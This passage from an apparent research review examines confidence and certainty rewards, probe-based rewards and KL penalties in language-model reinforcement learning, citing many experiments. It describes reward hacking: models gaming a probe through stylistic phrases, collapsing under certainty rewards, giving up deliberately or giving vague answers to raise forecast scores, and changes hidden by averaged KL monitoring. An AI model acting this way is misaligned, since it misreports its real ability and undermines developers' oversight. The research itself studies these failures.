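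He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with a majority-vote reward matched or beat training with the correct answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied four training settings across five rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings led to collapse after about 1,000 steps.

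The rewards failed in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole output made answers very short because every extra token lowers that probability. At 99% per token, a 100-token answer has a probability of 37%, and a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.004%.
- Both entropy-based rewards led to repetition because, like self-certainty, they average over tokens.
- Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data.

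He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the entropy-based rewards. In 22 cases, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

In a further test, they trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, again one at a time. The model still learned to solve two problems outside the training set. The same two had changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, so sharpening was already known to be able to fix them. Solving them again is therefore weaker evidence of general improvement than solving two new problems would have been.

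The model didn't collapse within 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a model can become certain about a few problems without changing how it approaches others. Even when they trained on 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was almost always wrong, accuracy improved on two competition benchmarks.

How soon a model collapses also depends on how good its initial preferences are. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He et al. propose using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which model to train.

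*No Free Lunch* (2025) attributes the early rise to the model learning to put its answers in the right format, and the later fall to it dropping transitional words, which are hard to predict but help it reason. But He and colleagues point out that this explanation doesn't predict which models will benefit. Their base models started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned versions, yet collapsed sooner.

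### Certainty rewards in programming

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested four certainty rewards on 6,753 programming problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, writes long chains of reasoning before its code. At training step 10, its responses averaged about 7,300 tokens. By step 100, the average had fallen to between 731 and 1,049 tokens under the certainty rewards, compared with about 5,300 under correctness-only training.

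Correctness-only training reached 15.4% on LiveCodeBench at step 100. The certainty rewards did about as well at their best, then declined:

| Certainty reward | Best accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Token-level entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Trajectory-level entropy | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Probability gap between the top two tokens | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |

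The test has 279 problems, so chance could explain differences of one or two points, but it is less likely to explain the fall under self-certainty.

In their appendix, Jin and colleagues report that the last three rewards in the table lengthened responses to at least 8,000 tokens, close to the limit, when training used 16 samples per problem. The main experiment also used 16 samples per problem, but its responses shrank. Both results can be true only if responses first became shorter and later much longer, or if separate runs behaved very differently. In either case, the model became more certain while its accuracy fell.

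Jin and colleagues also found that after training on self-certainty, the model was surer of both right and wrong programs, and the difference in certainty between them was smaller than after correctness-only training. The Intuitor paper reports the opposite on MATH-500, where self-certainty separated right and wrong answers better after Intuitor than after GRPO. The studies used different tasks and models, so both results may be correct.

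The damage can persist after the reward that caused it is removed. When Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to correctness-only training at step 50, accuracy reached 15.1% after 40 more steps. When they switched at step 105, it reached only 12.0%. GRPO has few differences to reinforce when a model keeps producing nearly the same output. Models trained on token-level entropy recovered better, reaching 14.8% after a switch at step 105.

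Some of the early benefit may have had little to do with certainty. In a version of the 1.5B experiment with longer responses, the model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench after training with random rewards, compared with 14.5% with the best certainty reward and 18.5% with correctness-only training. Random rewards also did about as well as certainty rewards on a 7B coding model. But in a test by Intuitor's developers, random rewards severely damaged Qwen2.5-3B.

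One model, Qwen3-4B, did benefit from certainty rewards. It scored 41.5% on the same LiveCodeBench test with self-certainty and 34.6% with correctness-only training, and the advantage lasted until the end of the 105-step run. On a newer set of LiveCodeBench problems, the scores were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. Jin and colleagues suggest that certainty rewards work better in sufficiently capable models, but the 7B model didn't benefit, so size alone can't explain the difference.

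### A predictor as reward and as baseline

A predictor of success can start out accurate and still fail as a reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied this in a Stanford student report, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. Their task was Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a program that checked its answers, then fitted a linear probe to the model's activations at the end of its reasoning. The probe separated right and wrong attempts with an AUROC of 0.98. Using it to choose the best of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

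The probe's predicted chance of success then became the only training reward. It acted as a kind of certainty reward, because a high prediction earned a high reward whether or not it was right. Over 100 steps, the average prediction rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the average score from the checking program fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The two measures stayed close for about the first 30 steps, so a short test would have missed the problem.

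In a second run, which started from a model without previous reinforcement learning, the model raised its score by writing in a style that the probe associated with right answers, without solving the problems. The probe had learned that certain phrases, such as "step by step", often accompanied right answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven such features of style. Every output from the model trained on the probe contained three or more of them, compared with 15% of outputs from the model trained with the checking program. The correlation between these features and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

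The probe stayed fixed, but it read activations from a copy of the model that the training program updated every round. Updating the model that does the scoring therefore didn't prevent exploitation here, although it had in the Intuitor comparison.

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose using the probe only as a baseline. A baseline is the expected score that training subtracts from the actual score to judge whether an attempt did better than expected:

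advantage = score from the checking program − average prediction for the other attempts

If the probe gives the other attempts an average of 0.4, a right answer gets an advantage of +0.6. A wrong but well-formed answer, which the program scores at 0.1, gets −0.3. An attempt's own prediction doesn't enter its advantage, so the model isn't rewarded for writing in a style that raises that prediction. Subtracting this baseline doesn't change the average direction of training, though it may make the updates less noisy. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue for this design from theory but didn't test it.

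One experiment tested a compromise that multiplied the probe's prediction by the program's score to set the reward. A well-formed wrong answer could then receive at most 0.1, however high the prediction. Final accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 60.7% for the program's score alone, and the model didn't collapse. Another version used the probe to choose the better half of each group of attempts for training, while the program supplied the rewards. Accuracy changed little, but the average number of answers in each output fell from 1.83 to 0.91. A predictor can therefore change a model's style even if it is only used to select examples. All of these training experiments used one very small model and one arithmetic task.

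### Do accuracy-scored forecasts have the same effect?

There is no direct evidence so far that training on accuracy-scored forecasts leads models to answer easier sub-questions, or to give vaguer or shorter answers, in order to be surer. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found that badly designed rewards can lead a model to answer incorrectly so that its confidence is calibrated, but that makes the model sure its answer is wrong. RLCR usually lowers stated confidence because it corrects overconfidence, whereas a reward for certainty would raise it.

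However, the experiments so far were unlikely to detect this behaviour because they used mathematics problems and short factual questions. These have fixed answers, and the grader marks vague replies wrong, so a model can't raise its score by answering an easier question instead.

On open-ended questions, however, RLCR can increase the advantage of vague answers. Suppose someone asks when an event happened, and the grader accepts any true statement. A model might be 70% sure of the year and 99% sure of the century. Under correctness-only training, the average reward is 0.70 for the year and 0.99 for the century, so the vaguer answer already has an advantage of 0.29. Under RLCR, the average reward is the square of the chance of being right, which is 0.49 for the year and 0.98 for the century, so the advantage rises to 0.49.

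More generally, once the model is more than 50% sure, RLCR gives more reward for each extra point of certainty than correctness-only training does. It could therefore strengthen a preference for safe answers wherever the grader accepts them. A decoupled reward would avoid this extra pressure, but its reward for correctness would still favour answering with the century.

*LoVeC* (2025) comes closest to testing this directly. It uses reinforcement learning to train models to state their confidence as they write long answers. The paper compares trained versions of Llama 3 with versions that had no reinforcement learning on answer length, factual accuracy and how much the sentences differ in meaning. It reports no evidence of reward hacking. These checks would probably catch a model that shortened its answers or repeated itself, but they could miss one that replaced precise claims with vague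 ones of similar length, since vague claims are more likely to be true and can still differ from each other.

Models learn to make safer claims under a related kind of training that rewards true statements without asking for forecasts. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a common failure was that models avoided errors by giving very brief or uninformative answers. The researchers added a reward for more informative answers and another for making more claims, but neither fully resolved the conflict between accuracy and detail.

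Models can also add true statements that don't help the reader. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that rewarding only factual precision raised it by 24.7 percentage points. But the trained model's answers won 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision.

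Rewarding relevance doesn't always stop a model from adding true but off-topic claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a method whose reward included relevance but gave it so little weight that these claims still raised the score. For every method that produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained such claims, so this reward can't be the only cause.

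Averaging a forecast score over the claims in a long answer could reward a model for adding easy claims. Each one stated with high confidence would raise the average, much as adding an already solved problem raised self-certainty in the offline test of Intuitor. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model with RLCR and another on correctness alone, using questions that allow both precise and vague answers. They could then compare how specific and relevant the answers are and how many are true.

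## How much does a KL penalty hold in place?

When a model learns to give up on hard problems or to pad its answers, it moves away from the policy it started with, and a KL penalty charges for that movement. On a single prompt, the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the current policy from the reference policy is

KL = average of ln(current probability / reference probability)

where the average runs over outputs sampled from the current policy. The result is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat. If the reference model gives up on a problem 10% of the time and the current model always gives up, in the same words, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats.

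### What the penalty costs

With a penalty of strength b, training tries to maximize

average reward − b × KL

The formula that He and colleagues apply to certainty rewards gives the best policy:

best probability = reference probability × e^(reward/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this policy into the objective, which then becomes b ln Z minus b times the divergence between the current policy and the best one. The first term is a constant. The second is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are the same.

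For two options whose rewards differ by d, the best policy multiplies the reference odds by e^(d/b), where b is the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty therefore discourages change but doesn't rule out any output that the reference model could produce. If the reward for a behaviour is large enough compared with b, the best policy will favour it even if the reference model rarely produces it.

Suppose a model gives up 10% of the time on a problem it solves 20% of the time when it tries. Under Brier-2, an honest attempt gets an average reward of −0.12 and giving up gets 0, so the odds of giving up rise by a factor of e^(0.12/b).

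| Penalty strength b | Chance of giving up | Share of outputs that are right | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 10% | 18% | 0 |
| 1 | 11% | 17.8% | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 14.6% | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 69% | 6.2% | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 2.3 |

At b = 0.005, the KL penalty for giving up every time is 0.005 × 2.3, or about 0.012 points of reward. The model gains 0.108 points by no longer making attempts that lose points on average.

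For simplicity, this example assumes that the model's confidence in its attempts is already calibrated and that stating that confidence adds nothing to the KL. It also holds the success rate of an attempt at 20%, whereas real training might raise it.

A stronger penalty would hold the behaviour in place, but it would also limit learning. With two options, the probability of choosing either one can change by at most d/(4b), whatever the starting point. Keeping the change in the example within five percentage points under this bound requires b = 0.6. In correctness-only training with the same penalty strength, if the model starts out solving a problem 20% of the time, the best policy solves it 57% of the time. Without the penalty, the best policy would always solve it.

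The penalty also preserves faults. Under RLCR's reward, an honest attempt in the example is worth 0.04 and giving up is worth 0, so the best policy without a penalty would never give up. With b = 0.04, the best policy still gives up 3.9% of the time.

### How much can behaviour change at a given KL?

Pinsker's inequality limits how far the probability of any event can move:

change in probability ≤ √(KL/2)

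The event can be anything an output does or doesn't do, such as giving up, refusing, or choosing a particular answer. At 0.11 nats, its probability can change by at most 24 percentage points, and the chance of giving up in the example rises by 17. At 1.0 nat, the limit is 71 points and the rise is 59. Above 2 nats, the limit exceeds 100 points, so the inequality no longer constrains the change. To guarantee that no behaviour's probability shifts by more than five points, a developer would have to keep the KL of the whole output below 0.005 nats.

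A total KL of 1.0 nat is very small for a long output, since an output's KL is the sum of the contributions from its tokens. If a model reasons at length before it either answers or gives up, its output might have 1,000 tokens, for an average of 0.001 nats per token. If the change were spread evenly, no token's probability would move by more than about two percentage points at any step, and the model might only be wording things a little differently. But the whole nat can also fall on the one token where the model begins either an answer or the word "Unknown". The average would still be 0.001, but the change would be enough to take the model from giving up one time in ten to giving up two times in three.

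The GRPO objective in Kim and colleagues' paper averages the penalty over the tokens of each output. It also averages the reward term, so averaging doesn't necessarily weaken the penalty. But a developer who monitors the average could wrongly conclude from a value of 0.001 that little has changed.

Averaging the KL over prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them. If the KL is 1.0 nat on one problem in a hundred and zero on the rest, the average is 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average shift in probability to seven percentage points, but the chance of giving up on the affected problems can rise from 10% to 69%.

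The usual penalty is also much smaller for dropping a behaviour than for adopting one. Raising the chance of giving up from 10% to 100% adds 2.3 nats, while lowering it from 10% to zero adds 0.1. If the model uses an unusual method in 1% of its attempts, losing that method altogether adds only 0.01 nats. A KL penalty therefore does little to preserve the variety in a model's repeated attempts at a problem.

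The usual penalty is the "reverse" KL, which averages over the current model's outputs. The "forward" KL averages over the reference model's outputs instead, and it becomes infinite if the current model assigns zero probability to any output the reference could produce. Pinsker's inequality holds for both.

### Which prompts and tokens the penalty covers

A KL penalty acts only on the prompts where the training program computes it. If a developer added one to Kim and colleagues' method on the forecasting prompt alone, it would resist the changes to the forecasts that the training is supposed to produce. The solver could still drift by any amount through the shared weights without increasing the penalty.

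It makes more sense to apply the KL penalty to the prompts where the model solves problems than to those where it forecasts its own success. Phasic Policy Gradient used a KL term in a similar way for video games. Even then, a penalty on mathematics problems doesn't directly limit how the model's answers to medical questions change.

When a single output contains reasoning, an answer and a confidence, it also matters which tokens the KL penalty covers. If it covers all of them, it penalizes the model for lowering its stated confidence. That penalty can be large for an overconfident model, because it rarely states low confidence. If a model starts out stating a suitably low confidence 5% of the time, always stating it adds ln(20), or 3.0 nats, of KL, which is more than the 2.3 nats for giving up every time in the worked example.

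The simplification about confidence therefore makes the penalty look better than it is. Suppose the reference model states a confidence of 0.2 in 5% of its attempts and 0.97 in the rest, and gives up with zero confidence 10% of the time, as before. Under Brier-2, an attempt at 0.97 is worth −1.31 on average. With b = 0.1 and a penalty on every token, the best policy gives up 88% of the time instead of 27%, because overconfident attempts lose heavily and the penalty makes honest low confidence harder to reach than giving up. If the penalty left out the confidence tokens, the best policy would again give up 27% of the time.

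### The same setting can have different strengths

How strongly a KL penalty of 0.1 restrains a policy depends on the scale of the rewards. Standard GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation before weighing them against the penalty. At the start of the worked example, the standard deviation of the Brier-2 rewards is about 0.084, so a difference of 0.12 becomes about 1.4. The penalty of 0.1 then acts roughly like a penalty of 0.008 on the original rewards, and the model eventually gives up almost every time. The penalty's effect weakens further during training, because the rewards vary less once the model gives up in most outputs.

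The penalty limits only the speed of change if the program replaces the reference with the latest policy after each round. With b = 0.1 and a reset after each round, the chance of giving up in the example goes from 10% to 27%, then 55%, 80% and 93%. With a fixed reference, it would stop at 27%. He and colleagues prove that majority voting drives a model towards a single answer, but their proof uses the previous round's policy as the reference, so it covers the resetting case. With a fixed reference, the other answers would keep some probability, though a negligible amount if the penalty were weak.

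### What happened when researchers added a penalty

Damani et al. and Kim et al. didn't use a KL penalty, so their experiments can't show how well one works. Guo et al. used one in their work on self-explanation, and the model's answers still drifted.

The most detailed comparisons come from experiments with certainty rewards. Jin and colleagues also left the penalty out of their main experiments, but they retrained their 1.5B model with the penalty set to b = 0.005. The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench and response length at the end of each run. Early in training, responses averaged about 7,300 tokens.

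| Certainty reward | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, b = 0.005 | Tokens, no penalty | Tokens, b = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3% | 13.0% | 607 | 1,460 |
| Token-level entropy | 13.9% | 12.7% | 8,100 | 1,038 |
| Trajectory-level entropy | 13.9% | 14.2% | 8,000 | 1,170 |
| Probability gap between the top two tokens | 13.3% | 14.1% | 8,180 | 1,170 |

The KL penalty applies to the whole output distribution, but response length, the distribution's most visible feature, still fell by at least four-fifths in all four runs. Each run also ended one to three points below its own best accuracy.

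The penalty appears to help most for self-certainty, but the run with the penalty stopped at step 80, while the run without it continued to step 200. A fairer comparison uses the unpenalized model at step 90, when its responses had already fallen below 1,000 tokens. The penalized model's responses were about 1,460 tokens long at step 80. The penalty may have slowed the shortening a little, but most of it had already happened by then.

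Jin and colleagues report that the penalty worked more clearly on the other three rewards, where it kept responses from growing to the length limit. They also report that it preserved more variety, measured by trajectory entropy, for two of these rewards. The final entropy with the penalty was 0.145 for the trajectory-level reward and 0.318 for the reward based on the probability gap, compared with values close to zero without it.

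But at step 100 of the main experiment, which had no penalty, responses were also short and entropy was between 0.10 and 0.21. If the unpenalized models first shortened their responses and later lengthened them, the penalized runs may have ended before the lengthening began. Only the entropy of 0.318 is clearly outside the range seen at step 100.

Jin and colleagues repeated the test on a 7B coding model. The penalty again slowed the rise in certainty and the loss of variety under all four rewards. They report no substantial improvement in final accuracy for trajectory-level entropy and the probability gap.

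He and colleagues tested the same penalty strength, 0.005, on mathematics. With majority voting, the penalty gave small early gains, made training more variable and delayed the collapse by about 40 steps. They judged this too little to justify the memory a reference model uses. With certainty rewards, the penalty made little difference to training or test accuracy, although the two entropy rewards did slightly better on the accuracy of the answers the model was most certain of.

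They name self-certainty as an exception because the model trained on it with a penalty did not collapse. However, training on self-certainty was also stable in their tests without a penalty, whatever the number of samples per problem, so the penalty may have made no difference.

He and colleagues expected more from the penalty and suggest that it opposes the reward, so training swings between the two. They also argue that a penalty designed for fixed rewards can't stabilize a reward that changes with the policy. The formula for the best policy suggests a simpler explanation, that 0.005 is far too weak. Majority voting gives a reward of 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other, so a penalty of 0.005 allows the odds of that answer to rise by a factor of e^200. To keep an answer that starts at 10% from passing 50%, the penalty coefficient b would have to be at least 0.46, about 90 times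 as large, even before GRPO rescales the rewards.

These two studies therefore show that a very weak penalty doesn't prevent collapse, as the mathematics predicts. They don't show what a strong penalty would do, because neither tested any value other than zero or 0.005. A strong penalty would probably prevent the collapse, but it would also prevent much of the early gain, since a certainty reward produces both by sharpening the same preferences.

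### Protecting the answers while training the forecasts

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to judge whether a proposed answer to a question was right. They used about 20,000 graded answers and trained only adapters. To keep each model near its starting point, they added a penalty on changes in the probabilities of the answer tokens.

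Averaged over six models, the penalty greatly improved the forecasts:

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 29.9% | 70.2% |
| With the penalty | 10.8% | 71.6% |

These models still learned to forecast when a KL penalty held their answers in place. The penalty made their confidence much better calibrated but hardly changed how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. It may have worked mainly by limiting overfitting to the graded examples.

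Kapoor and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with an equal mixture of both and averages the two KL values. It worked better than the forward or reverse KL, which they also tried, but they don't claim a principled reason for the choice. Unlike KL, the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for a single token. This limits the penalty for a complete reversal, so it may be a poor guard against a model that learns to give up at one decisive token.

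Kapoor and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the adapted models still answered questions as well as before. The original model wrote the answers and the adapted one only judged them, so the training couldn't affect the answers. In Yax and colleagues' similar design, the adapted models lost the ability to answer questions. Kapoor and colleagues hope for a single model that both answers and judges, but they expect it to be harder to train, because the correctness labels would change as the model's answers changed.

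Keeping separate weights for the solver and the forecaster leaves the solver completely unchanged, which no penalty can do. The forecaster doesn't have to start from the same model as the solver. Mistral 7B was better at telling Llama 2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones than Llama 2 7B was. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods. Training a small classifier on a frozen model's features takes less compute but did noticeably worse on open-ended questions, so the forecaster seems to benefit from changing its own features. Keeping separate weights requires storing a second set and switching to it for each forecast.

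### Does a small KL mean little damage elsewhere?

A developer can't compute the KL on every task a model might be given. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL on the training task can partly substitute for those measurements. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks to measure forgetting. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning that scored their answers as right or wrong, with no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning on answers from another source.

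At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning left older abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them. Across dozens of runs, the forward KL on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues examined the link more closely in a small network that had learned to sort digits into even and odd and to recognize clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about clothing. When the network was shown an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct answer, so many different policies were equally accurate.

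| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the digits | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the digits | 0.93 |
| Total variation (largest change in any event's probability) | 0.80 |
| Changes in the network's weights, best of three measures | 0.58 |

They also worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy on the digit task with the least KL. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that forgetting depends on how far the policy moves, not on which algorithm is used.

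Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy less because it learns from the model's own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, reinforcement learning finds the always-right policy closest to the starting one. That policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. The proof assumes idealized conditions that neural networks don't generally meet, but their experiments also support the explanation. Training only on the model's own correct answers moved the policy about as little as GRPO did.

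So a model trained by RLCR or by Kim and colleagues' method may stay fairly close to its starting policy without a KL penalty. The same reasoning favours training the model to forecast on accurate estimates that it sampled itself, rather than on labels that it would rarely have written. No experiment described here has compared how the two approaches affect the solver.

However, keeping the model close to its starting point does not rule out deliberate failure. In the worked example, the model initially answers correctly 18% of the time and gives up 10% of the time. Always answering correctly is 1.7 nats from that starting point and always giving up is 2.3 nats from it, so a KL limit loose enough to allow the model to always answer correctly is almost loose enough to allow it to always give up.

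KL is also an imperfect guide to forgetting. If the link holds for forecasting, a large KL on the forecasting prompts would be a sign that the solver may have changed. But training is supposed to change the forecasts a great deal, which itself raises the KL. Shenfeld and colleagues also measured damage to unrelated tasks, whereas forecasting and solving concern the same problems and may affect each other more strongly, for better or worse. The researchers don't know why a larger KL goes with more forgetting, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

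## Does forecasting before the attempt change the attempt?

A forecast made before the work is finished can change the attempt even if the model's weights stay the same. The model can read a forecast it has just written, or an internal estimate of its chances can guide its next steps. The training program can also use forecasts to decide which problems the model attempts and how long it may work on them.

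### Reading a written forecast

In CoCA, the method from *Confidence Before Answering*, the model writes its confidence first and then its reasoning and answer. For each problem, the program samples a group of outputs and scores the two parts separately:

- The answer gets 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The confidence gets minus the squared difference between it and the group's success rate.

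Each reward trains only the tokens it scores. If 4 of 16 outputs are right, a confidence of 0.75 gets a reward of −0.25 and a confidence of 0.25 gets a reward of 0, whether or not that particular answer was right.

This design leaves little incentive for self-fulfilling forecasts, because each output's confidence can influence only one of the results in the group's success rate. In the earlier example of a self-fulfilling forecast, training with groups of 16 would settle at a forecast of about 0.668, compared with an honest forecast of 0.667.

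The reward for correct answers also discourages self-fulfilling forecasts. A correct answer earns the same reward after a confidence of 0.1 as after 0.9, so the model gains nothing by giving up after a low forecast. But it gets little training in persisting after low forecasts if it rarely makes them for problems it can solve.

The table compares CoCA with correctness-only training on Qwen2.5 models, all trained on mathematics. It gives the percentage of right answers.

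| Model and task | Correctness only, no stated confidence | Correctness only, asked for confidence | CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 39.4 | 30.9 | 36.9 |
| 1.5B, code | 57.2 | 39.0 | 46.7 |
| 1.5B, factual questions | 19.8 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
| 3B, mathematics | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| 3B, code | 69.0 | 34.6 | 67.4 |
| 3B, factual questions | 26.0 | 23.9 | 24.7 |
| 7B, mathematics | 50.2 | 51.5 | 47.9 |
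| 7B, code | 76.6 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| 7B, factual questions | 31.4 | 30.7 | 28.9 |

CoCA scores below the models that only answer in eight of the nine rows, mostly by one to three points. Some of these losses are weak evidence. The 7B model's loss in mathematics comes mainly from four AIME problems, and it did better on the 500 problems of MATH-500 (85.4% against 80.6%). The 1.5B model's loss in code is stronger evidence, because its accuracy on the HumanEval programming test fell from 56.7% to 37.8%.

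Having to state a confidence first can make a model less accurate if it hasn't been trained to do so. The 3B model's accuracy on code halved when the prompt asked for a confidence, although the 7B model's barely changed. The drop could be a formatting problem, and it doesn't show that forecasting 0.2 rather than 0.8 changes the answer.

CoCA also tests applying both rewards to the whole output. Accuracy was 52.8% in mathematics, compared with 49.9% for separate rewards, and almost equal on the other tasks. Three AIME problems account for most of the difference in mathematics. Failing deliberately wouldn't increase the total reward here if the program simply adds the two rewards. An honest attempt with a chance of success p earns about p, because averaging over the group removes most of the luck from the forecast's target.

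Training on confidence alone, after a first stage on correctness, raised the confidence reward but made the outputs much shorter. When asked for the x that makes the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) parallel, the model wrote a confidence of 0.003 and then asked for more context. Writing the low number might have led the model to give up. Or training might have made it likely to give up anyway, in which case the low number was a correct prediction.

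### Testing whether the number matters

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing the forecast a model has written and then letting it continue. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 20% of the time, and forecasts both rates correctly. Its forecasts would correlate with success even if they had no influence on its answers. But if it still solved the easy problem 90% of the time after researchers changed its forecast to 20%, the forecast evidently would not be affecting its success rate.

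*Confidence Before Answering* doesn't report a test of whether forecasting first changes the attempt. Its trained Qwen models have AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88 in mathematics, so their forecasts are informative, but AUROC doesn't measure whether forecasting affects the answers.

Ordinary training samples could provide a weaker test. When a model writes its confidence before anything else, the numbers it writes for the same problem differ only because of random sampling. If outputs that begin with 0.8 succeed reliably more often than those that begin with 0.6 on the same problem, the number must have affected the attempt. But a trained model may write almost the same number every time, so testing a large change would still require deliberately replacing the number.

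*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) did the opposite with models that answer first, changing the answer and measuring the confidence the model then stated. When it replaced a wrong answer from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with another plausible wrong answer, the model's confidence fell. The stated confidence depended on which answer was in the context but hardly on whether that answer was right. The same technique would also work for changing a forecast and measuring the answer that follows.

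The question matters more for long tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent states with every action how likely the whole task is to succeed. If earlier forecasts stay in the context, a low one at the third step could influence every later step.

### An internal estimate of success

A model may also act on an estimate that it never writes down. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for one in Qwen3-8B:

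1. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate 300 conversations in which a model edits paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. After each attempt, the user replies +1 or −1.
2. Partway through, the model works out the rule. In the next paragraph it edits, Jiang and colleagues compared the average activations before and after the point where the text satisfies the rule.
3. They averaged the difference over all conversations. The resulting direction is the "value axis", and a higher position on it should mean that the model is more likely to reach its goal.

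At layers 21 and 22, the axis separated text before that point from text after it, with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 rules not used to build the axis. It also tracked the model's confidence in mathematics. In 4,550 attempts at AIME problems, about 35% contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck", and the value on the axis fell sharply just before these phrases.

Researchers tested whether the estimate affects behaviour by adding the direction that represents it to the model's activations while the model worked, or subtracting it. Raising the estimate made the model backtrack less, and lowering it made the model backtrack more. The intervention also changed how often the model said that a partial solution would lead to the right answer. On 225 programming problems, raising the estimate produced shorter programs with fewer comments, while lowering it produced longer programs with rambling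 explanations.

The extra checking prompted by a low estimate could make that estimate wrong by helping the model succeed. But the experiment counted backtracking phrases, not right answers, so it doesn't show whether the checking helped.

These experiments show that an internal estimate affects behaviour. They don't show that training a model to predict its success strengthens that link, because none of the models had been trained that way. To find out, researchers could apply the same amount of steering before and after self-prediction training and compare the effects.

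But other training can change the estimate. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen3-8B to pick a particular word from a list, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The preferred word had the highest value of the options in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards. When 20 of these models had to use their preferred word in function and variable names, their programs became shorter and had fewer comments. Models trained to avoid a word showed the opposite effect.

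They note that there are many reasonable ways to build such an axis and that theirs may include features specific to the guessing game. For example, the text after the rule is satisfied always comes later in the paragraph, so the axis could partly encode position.

### Deciding whether to attempt a question

A model's internal confidence can also affect whether it attempts a question at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. They built a confidence direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. The model abstained less often when steered towards high confidence and more often when steered towards low confidence.

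This result comes partly from how Kumaran and colleagues constructed the direction. They ranked questions by how much more confident the model was in its best answer than in abstaining. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the other group, so the direction may partly encode the choice to abstain.

Another steering experiment suggests a self-fulfilling effect. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) found that pushing a model's activations towards "easier" improved its accuracy and reduced hallucination. But a problem's difficulty isn't the same as the model's own chance of solving it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports that the length of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning follows how hard people find a problem rather than how likely the model is to fail. The model's activations contain information about its chances,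 but that information doesn't seem to determine how long it reasons.

### Training an estimate that the model never writes

The closest test of whether self-prediction training changes an attempt in progress comes from Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*. Their method, ConfSFT, works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a problem as usual. The program finds points just before the word "Wait".
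2. At each point, the program asks for the model's current answer and computes the average probability of its tokens, using a geometric mean.
3. Fine-tuning teaches the model to predict that figure as a percentage. The loss covers only the percentage, not the reasoning or the phrase that introduces it.
4. The program samples new reasoning from the updated model and repeats the process, for up to eight rounds.

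The target is the model's certainty about its current answer, and the program never checks whether that answer is right. After training, the model solves problems with its ordinary prompt, without writing forecasts. The table gives averages over five tests of mathematics, science and code.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 64.1% | 65.2% | 11.1% |
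| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8% | 60.1% | 10.3% |
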